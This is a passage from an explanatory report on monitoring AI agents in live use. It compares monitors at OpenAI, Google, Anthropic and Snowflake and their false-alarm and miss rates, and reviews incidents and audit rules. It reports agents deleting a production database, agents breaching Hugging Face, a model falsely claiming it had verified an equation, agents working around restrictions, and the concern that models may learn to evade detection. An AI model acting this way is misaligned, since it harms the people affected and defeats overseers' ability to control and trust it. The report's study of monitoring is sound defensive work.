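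Many agents state no confidence, so the monitor has no figures to apply the rule to. The harness can ask the agent for a confidence figure after each new item of evidence and before the final report, or ask whether the evidence is sufficient. If neither works, the monitor can look for a change in the agent's wording from "might" to "is", as in the case of the silent audio player. It can also require at least one relevant, independent item of evidence before any risky action, whatever the agent's confidence.

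The hardest failure to detect occurs when a checker shares the agent's errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of over 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. If the agent and the checker both assume that timeouts always mean a broken database, the checker will accept a timeout in the log as proof that the database is broken.

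Adding more checkers of the same kind won't reveal an error they all share. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if agents see a problem only through the same internal representation, no statistic calculated from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. An operator needs a check that doesn't depend on that representation, such as rerunning a test or querying the database from another machine. To measure what the checker misses, the operator can also give the checker traces from past outages whose causes engineers have confirmed, including some that the agent misdiagnosed.

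## What monitoring of live deployments has found

OpenAI, Google, Snowflake and Anthropic have all described monitors that run on live agents, but they have published much more about what the monitors flagged than about what the monitors missed. Misses are harder to count in a live service than in a test on recorded runs, where the tester knows which runs are unacceptable. Nobody has a list of the unacceptable sessions in a live service, and people mostly look at the sessions that the monitor flags.

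### Reviewing sessions after they end

According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole trace, including the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and looks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It assigns a category and severity level, and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers.

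In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. Many came from employees deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as a model that schemes. Tarre does not report how many alerts were real problems, so the monitor's precision is unknown.

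Less than 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. If the total was 20 million sessions, up to 20,000 could have been unmonitored, or 20 for every moderate-severity alert. Anthropic has also had such a gap. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 risk report covers a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

From the reviews, OpenAI also learned that the wording of a developer prompt in its own harness had encouraged agents to work around restrictions. Changing the wording made these incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

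OpenAI has since used its monitor to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with an older model, GPT-5.5. According to its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the opening parts of real internal coding sessions and had both models continue from the same points, while another model simulated the tool results. The monitor then graded the last turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

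GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Both models started from the same points, so the difference can't be due to a change in the mix of tasks. Monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. This is the clearest published case of a company measuring a change in agent behaviour against a baseline from live work.

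### Pausing a session while it runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's trace while the agent works. If the agent seems to be crossing a limit set by the user or by a safety rule, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A review half an hour after the session can improve a prompt, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting files.

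OpenAI built it after trying out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that tests before deployment hadn't revealed, and OpenAI suspended internal access. Some of these actions were objectionable only as a sequence. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is one way for behaviour to drift within a run. Training the model to remember instructions kept its behaviour acceptable for longer.

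To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but OpenAI gives no rates. The model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, so if the monitor flags nothing, there may have been no bad action to catch.

OpenAI rated every missed action as low-severity. One was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but someone judging it by its intended effect might have rated it more severe.

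The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often. It hasn't published how many of the interruptions were unnecessary. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitors the full traces, including chains of thought, of all internal work with GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

### Screening for unusual sessions

Having a capable model read every session is expensive, so Google's Agent Anomaly Detection gives most sessions only a cheap statistical check. Google announced it in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. By September it was in private preview, open only to customers who had applied.

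Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all traffic for outliers. A language model then reads the unusual sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The last layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters in cases that need a closer look.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that can list a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical layer flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls, and the language model classifies the activity as systematic copying of the catalogue. The system reports a critical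 finding with a probability of 95% and suggests limiting how often this user can call the tool.

That 95% is the monitor's confidence, not the agent's. Google Cloud defines the score as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. But an anomaly may be harmless, and an employee checking the stock might make the same request. Google's documentation doesn't report how well calibrated the score is or give detection or false-positive rates.

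The analysis happens outside the live run, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the action it is analysing. An application can retrieve the finding and block later tool calls. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 items and the finding arrives after 60 calls. The user already has 6,000 items, but the application can still protect the other 4,000.

Google's monitoring service works only with agents that are built with Google's development kit for Python, run on Google's platform and store their logs in the United States. Google calls an eligible agent "monitored" as soon as the service discovers it, but the service does not analyse it until the operator turns analysis on.

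The language model can also find problems only in runs that the statistical layer flags. The statistical layer would probably not flag the run in the outage example, because its tool calls look normal. The language model would then never receive that run, though it might have detected that nothing supported the 90%.

### What a second stage costs

Anthropic has measured how a second stage changes both false alarms and missed cases. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks actions in the user's place before the agent carries them out. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the check.

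The first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
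|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the unauthorised actions that the first stage caught. It reviews only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed, but its slower reasoning is needed for fewer than one harmless action in ten. If one action in 1,000 were unauthorised, about 17% of blocks would be correct with both stages, compared with 1% with the first stage alone.

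With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

An operator also has to decide what a monitor may read. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into approving something, and hides tool results because they may contain malicious instructions. The classifier was worse at spotting unauthorised actions when it could read both. OpenAI found the opposite in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, where monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. The tests measured different things. A monitor can judge whether a user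 authorised a deletion mainly from the request and the command, but it may need the chain of thought to find the reason for an action.

Blocking is also less disruptive if the agent can carry on. Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked an action and lets it look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually only means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands over to a person.

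People aren't necessarily better at these checks. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work, during which researchers replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful. But rejections fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that repetition made people less attentive. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests but points out that it missed 11% of the commands.

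Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference may come from who they were and what they were working on.

### Why authorised work looks like misconduct

The most detailed count of false alarms comes from the data company Snowflake, whose staff reviewed 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged. They read the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes:

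| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real problems, only 8% of the flags would be correct. At ten minutes per session, the review would take about 100 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed case. Reviewers who see 27 harmless sessions for every real one may also become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did.

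Most of the false alarms came from security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system data and work to speed up code. Security work often involves the same actions as misconduct. To check that a customer can't open another customer's files, an engineer has to try to open them, as an intruder would. The engineer's attempt differs from an intruder's in who asked for it, whether they had permission and what happened next. The permission may be recorded in a work ticket or staff directory that the detector doesn't read. Snowflake concluded that "mechanism and model confidence were poor substitutes for context".

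The same difficulty could arise at the hosting company. Suppose an agent queries the databases of 50 customers in one evening. This is good work if an engineer asked it to find every shop affected by a faulty release, but far beyond its authority if its task was to repair one shop, and the queries could be identical in both cases.

Adding context can remove many false alarms. Snowflake describes a two-stage detector in which a small model screens the traces and a stronger one assesses those it flags, using information about people's roles and permissions. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 security-testing sessions, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant. Once it took into account what each participant was allowed to test, it issued no alerts.

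In another trial, on about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One flag was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were doing ordinary development work that looked like a network scan. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and this trial counted people instead of sessions, so one correct flag in three is not directly comparable with the earlier 3.4%.

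A detector that gives too much weight to a person's role may overlook a security tester who misuses that role or an agent that goes beyond the authorised test. Snowflake doesn't report planting any misuse in the first trial, so the absence of alerts is evidence that the detector raises few false alarms, but not that it catches misuse.

Snowflake now processes about 18,000 internal traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If 3.4% of these flags were correct, as in the review of 610 sessions, the detector would find about one real problem a day. Snowflake hasn't published how many of these flags were correct, so the actual share may be quite different.

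### Counting the cases that monitors miss

Precision doesn't show what share of real problems a monitor finds. Snowflake's detector found 21 real problems, with a precision of 3.4%. Its precision would be the same whether the sessions it examined contained 21 real problems or 210, but in the second case it would have missed 90% of them. Snowflake warns that the review doesn't measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the sessions.

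OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and others that they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but Tarre doesn't give the number of reports. If there were 20, the monitor could still miss 14% of such cases. Employees also tend to report what they notice, so comparing the monitor with their reports can't measure how well it finds problems that people overlook. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the share of cases the monitor misses in ordinary use. Anthropic's 17% has a similar weakness, because its 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

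Testing monitors with planted problems avoids relying on what people happen to notice. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding traces for Anthropic, whose classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. In an OpenAI test, the company's monitor detected every case where an agent tried to sabotage code, although OpenAI says the test was easier than real monitoring in several respects. Such tests only measure how well a monitor detects the kinds of problem their designers thought of.

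A company can also check sessions that its monitor judged harmless. In Snowflake's trials, three language models independently reread every trace, and people reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. Snowflake hasn't published how many missed problems this found. If all three models overlooked the same problem, they would agree and no person would review it.

Having people read a random sample would avoid that problem, but the sample must be large to show that misses are rare. If reviewers read 300 unflagged sessions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of missed problems could still be 1%, which at Snowflake's volume would mean 180 a day, five times the maximum number of flags. To show with 95% confidence that missed problems were no more common than flags, reviewers would have to read about 1,500 sessions without finding a problem.

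Rereading old traces can reveal missed cases long afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later scan by Anthropic of 481 million transcripts, which covered an incident from January that nobody had discovered until August. Anthropic used simple signs of internet access to select 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to read. Such a scan can search old records for a known kind of problem, but its first stage can miss problems that nobody expected.

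A monitor may also miss a session because it fails. Snowflake's detector records errors and unreadable answers as failures instead of treating the session as harmless. Otherwise, a broken monitor would produce the same results as a working monitor watching a well-behaved agent.

The companies run these tests on their own systems, choose which results to publish and in most cases sell the product concerned. Outsiders can't check the figures without access to internal records. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received information about internal incidents from OpenAI and warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in alerts is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also tests whether the monitor still catches planted problems.

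### Results on unsupported confidence

None of these companies has published how often its agents become more confident without evidence. The closest figures are for related behaviour, in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI simulated ChatGPT conversations and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. Concealing uncertainty means failing to tell the user about a doubt, which can happen without any rise in confidence. The forecasts are uncertain. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false positive for each behaviour it tested and didn't correct for testing several. For GPT-5.5, simulated rates typically differed from real ones by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations cancels some of that error, but a 10% change is small compared with it.

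OpenAI lists overstated confidence and false claims of success among the behaviours of its internal coding agents that are usually low-severity. Its published comparison of the two models focuses on level 3, so it doesn't show how often agents overstated their confidence. The low-severity rating may be too low in cases like the outage, where an engineer could restart a healthy database because an agent reported 90% confidence without evidence.

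OpenAI's monitor has caught at least one clear case of an unsupported claim. GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. When the user challenged the claim, the model found that its script had inserted the expected answer. The monitor could detect this because it could compare the claim with the trace.

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can miss a misleading final answer. In OpenAI's tests with unavailable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised the failure in its reasoning and planned to disclose it, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. Anthropic's classifier reads the agent's commands but not the tool results or the agent's report, so in the outage example it couldn't detect that the log didn't support the diagnosis. It could still block the agent from restarting the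 database if the user had asked only for the cause of the outage.

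## Automatic checks and periodic audits: incidents, surveys and rules

How long a check can take depends on how soon the damage becomes permanent. In four recent incidents, the time from the start of the problem to its discovery ranged from a few minutes to at least six weeks:

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Delay | Check that could have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | April 24, 2026 | Same day | Under 10 minutes | Before the action |
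| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 9 days | During the run |
| OpenAI agents' access to a Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 11 weeks | Before the action, or soon after the run |
| Worse responses from Claude | Early August 2025 | Late August 2025 | About 3 weeks | After each run, combining results from many runs |

Four cases are too few to show the usual delay. It may be longer than in these cases, because any such list leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

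### A deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, reports that a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. In nine seconds, a single command removed the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

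Crane alerted the cloud provider, Railway, within ten minutes. A faster alarm would have helped very little, because the data was gone before anyone could react. Only a check that held the command until someone approved it could have prevented the deletion.

The agent had written instructions, but the rule Crane quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A checker that enforced that exact wording would have let the agent delete the database, because the deletion wasn't a Git command. A useful rule would have had to cover any deletion of stored data.

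When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model's account of its own past behaviour is generated text and may not give the real cause. If this account is right, the agent acted on a claim that no tool result supported. Requiring independent evidence before any risky action would also have exposed that lack of support.

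Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but commands sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since given both the same 48-hour delay. This makes slower checks useful, because a check can prevent permanent loss if

detection time + response time < time until the damage is permanent

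If there are 48 hours to act, a nightly check would usually be soon enough, even if engineers then needed four hours to respond, but a weekly check usually wouldn't be. Neither would be soon enough to stop a deletion that takes effect in nine seconds.

An action can cause harm before it is undone. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of PocketOS's customers couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab later reported that it had recovered everything.

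Some deletions are slow enough for a monitor to interrupt. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's work. If it deleted the files at a steady rate, a monitor that stopped it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of them.

### Alarms that did not stop a breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that there had been several earlier warnings:

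| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and notices forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
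| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

The nine-day delay in the first table understates how much warning OpenAI had, because its monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach began. People investigated and traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. Some attack-like behaviour is normal in such tests, which may be why they let the test continue. Snowflake's reviewers also had difficulty telling authorised security work from misconduct.

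OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also reports that after the second alert, incident-response leaders didn't realise how significant the agents' messages to one another were. A more sensitive monitor would not have solved this problem, because staff had already received the alert and misjudged it.

Even the third alert didn't point to Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Each company had part of the evidence, but neither could identify the whole incident from its own records.

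Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an automatic system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerting so that a severe signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

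For its investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. An operator that plans to investigate alarms with a language model should test beforehand that the model will process attack data.

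OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The second requirement may matter more than the first, because it means staff need a good reason to let a test continue. The June 27 test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

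An hour would probably have been enough in July, since about three days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this incident. A harder test would use incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't seen. It should also include ordinary cybersecurity tests, to measure how often the new rule would interrupt legitimate work.

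### Two slower discoveries

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later. A quarterly audit would have taken about as long, 45 days on average, if the auditors' sample had included the right run.

Automatic checks could have been much faster. If the operator had listed the websites the agents were allowed to use, the harness could have blocked the request before it left the company. A review of each trace soon after the run could have found the access within an hour. OpenAI already reviewed its internal coding sessions this way, but a review helps only if it covers the agents concerned and flags the site as off limits.

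The problem with Claude was different because no single response proved that anything was wrong. According to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem on the infrastructure bugs, the first complaints looked like the usual mix of user feedback, and the company investigated only when they persisted into late August. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

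Holding each response for approval wouldn't have helped much either, because many of the affected responses would have looked acceptable. Detecting this kind of fault requires scoring many responses and accumulating the results, as a CUSUM does. Anthropic's remedies included running its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### An instant alarm and a slow response

A survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, suggests that many organisations aren't ready to monitor agents against behavioural baselines. The survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents. About two in five rated their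 organisations very or extremely effective, so few gave an answer in between.

These answers are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and nobody tested the baselines. They are also hard to reconcile with other answers in the same survey. 87% of respondents said their organisations had mostly or fully put behavioural baselines into operation, and about 72% considered themselves better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software accounts than by people. This may be partly because most baselines describe human users. About 76% of organisations maintained baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half maintained them for AI agents.

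Abnormal AI benefits if companies believe they need better baselines, so its survey is weak evidence of how large the problem is. It is more useful as a description of the difficulties. One security chief described agent activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. His team might see the network traffic and still be unable to tell which agent had caused it. By the time anyone looked, the agent would be gone, so the harness would have to record its identity and task while the agent was running.

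Just over half of the respondents said that their organisations typically took at least four hours to investigate and fix an anomaly after detecting it. This figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including those that don't involve AI agents. If engineers at the hosting company took four hours to fix a rise in unsupported claims, that would be as long as the CUSUM takes to detect it, and the number of extra outputs with unsupported claims would rise from 14 to about 27.

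That delay is tolerable for a gradual fault in reports but far too long for an agent that is deleting files, so the harness must be able to pause the agent without waiting for a person. Pausing is usually easy to reverse, and an engineer can decide later whether the agent should continue.

### What practitioners still lack

Participants also raised concerns about rules for responding to alarms at the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, the US standards institute, in April and May 2025. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". One meeting had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and a larger one had 157 people. That adds up to 216, but the report, published in March 2026, gives a total of over 250.

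Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers. From these and the workshops, they derived six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service |
| Human factors | Whether its interactions with people are clear and of high quality |
| Security | Whether it is open to attack or misuse |
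| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects benefit people |

Behavioural drift falls mainly under functionality, but one incident can involve several categories. The breach of Hugging Face was a security failure and also a functionality failure, because the agents involved were meant to solve test problems and were not working as intended. If a separate team monitors each category, someone has to combine their findings.

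None of the six definitions mentions confidence. An agent that reports 90% confidence without evidence could fall under functionality, because its diagnosis may be wrong, or under human factors, because it misleads the engineer, so each team could assume the other was checking it. Uncertainty does appear among the obstacles common to all categories, where one participant complained that people ignored the uncertainty in monitoring results.

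On functionality, participants asked how to detect when a model was out of date, and how to measure drift when operators keep intervening in response to what they find. Intervention makes any baseline harder to interpret, because if engineers correct an agent every time its error rate rises, the recorded rate may stay flat while the agent needs more and more correction. Operators should therefore count corrections as well as errors.

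Participants also lacked reliable answers to compare an agent's output against. Rao and colleagues cite research reporting that such answers are often late, expensive or impossible to obtain in live use. Monitoring then has to rely on substitutes, such as checking whether the trace supports the diagnosis.

The report documents what participants and researchers consider difficult, but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or set an interval for checks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor as an open question.

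### What the law requires

Legal duties differ in whether they require ongoing monitoring or a periodic review:

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Monitor their operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
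| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Have an independent audit every year | 2028 |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

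Many agents will fall outside these duties. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that diagnoses outages for online shops probably would not, even though it could restart a customer's database.

None of the three EU articles specifies how often checks must run or how quickly they must detect a fault, so an operator has to work out a suitable detection delay from the harm its agent could do. Continuous logging also isn't the same as continuous monitoring, because faults recorded in a log go unnoticed unless a person or program checks it.

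The United States also has monitoring requirements for its own government's use of AI. Rao and colleagues cite a White House budget office memorandum that refers to continuous monitoring by federal agencies. But Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any kind of measurement after deployment, "potentially" continuous, which could include anything from a check on every action to an occasional study.

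An annual audit alone would detect problems very slowly. At the hosting company, the rise in unsupported claims from 2% to 6% would affect an average of about 14,600 additional outputs before an annual audit, and about 3,600 before a quarterly one.

A six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for annual audits. If a company deletes its logs after six months, an auditor who visits at the end of the year can't examine any from the first half. In August, Anthropic's scan of old transcripts found an incident from January. Under a six-month limit, those records might already have been deleted. Companies that rely on audits should keep logs for longer than the interval between audits, subject to privacy rules.

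### Why audits still matter

Audits are slow, but they can do several things that automatic checks can't. One is to provide an independent view. A company that designs, runs and reports on its own monitor has an interest in good results, and its staff may share assumptions about what is normal. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

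The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what independence requires in practice. In late July, OpenAI had published little detail, according to Forlini's (2026) headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI released a 37-page report on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis the same day.

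OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to July 13. That period covers the breach but leaves out the alerts of June 27 and July 5 and the discovery on July 19 and 20. The researchers could analyse how the agents behaved, but their assignment didn't cover why the earlier alerts had failed to stop them. An auditor whose client chooses the dates has limited independence, however good the analysis is, so auditors should be able to trace an incident back to its first warning.

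Audits can also cover agents and runs that are not monitored. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had focused less on research work, where the breach began. Improving a monitor does not help with runs it never receives. An auditor can use payment records, access rights and lists of running software to find every agent, then check which ones have no monitor.

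This may be necessary at many companies. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations struggle to define normal behaviour because they don't have a good inventory of their agents. An audit could also prevent some incidents that a monitor could only report. Before the deletion at PocketOS, an auditor could have found that the agent could reach an access key with far more authority than its owner realised, and that the database and its backups were on the same volume. Monitoring against a behavioural baseline would not have detected either problem, because neither was a change in the agent's behaviour.

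Finally, auditors can test the monitor itself by planting unsupported diagnoses in the hosting company's traces. If they plant 50 and the monitor detects 45, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If it detects only 30 of 50 the next year, it has clearly deteriorated.

The people who respond to alarms need testing too. Auditors could reread 60 alarms that engineers had dismissed as false. If all 60 dismissals were correct, probably fewer than 5% of all dismissals are wrong. The auditors should choose the sample themselves and include the most serious alarms, since a random selection could easily miss an important one.

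The baseline also needs periodic audits. An auditor can compare the current baseline with the behaviour the operator originally approved, and check whether repeated updates have made a fault look normal. An automatic monitor can't detect this if it compares behaviour only with the current baseline.

### Dividing the work

At the hosting company, the work could be divided as follows:

| When | Check | Response |
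|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Has an engineer approved this restart, and does independent evidence support it? | Hold the command |
| During a run | Has confidence risen further than the new evidence justifies? | Pause and request evidence |
| After a run | Does the report match the trace? | Correct the report and update the CUSUM |
| Every day | Have tool use or error rates changed for any type of task? | Look at a sample of traces |
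| Every quarter | Does the monitor still work, and does it cover every agent? | Repair the monitor or replace its baseline |

As the earlier comparison of delays showed, a daily test is enough for a gradual fault of this size, but each restart needs a check.

The company can also automate some of the auditors' work. If the monitor's model judge changes the day after a quarterly audit, any resulting fault could go unnoticed for almost three months. To catch such faults sooner, the company could plant ten known problems in its traces every day. A monitor that detects 90% of them will miss four or more on only about one day in 80. If its detection rate falls to 60%, it will miss four a day on average, and the company should notice within days. The auditors would then check that the planted problems were realistic and that nobody had tuned the monitor to recognise them.

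A fixed schedule is a poor guide to when an outside review is most useful. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked whether time or events should determine how often to monitor, and one suggested both. The same question applies to audits, because a new model, a major change to the harness or a serious alarm can make the previous audit's findings out of date.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the obvious time for such a review was after July 5, when the company found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. Independent reviewers might have needed more than two days to understand the agents' messages, and they might still have missed the danger. But the tests could have stayed paused during the review, though this would have delayed an evaluation.
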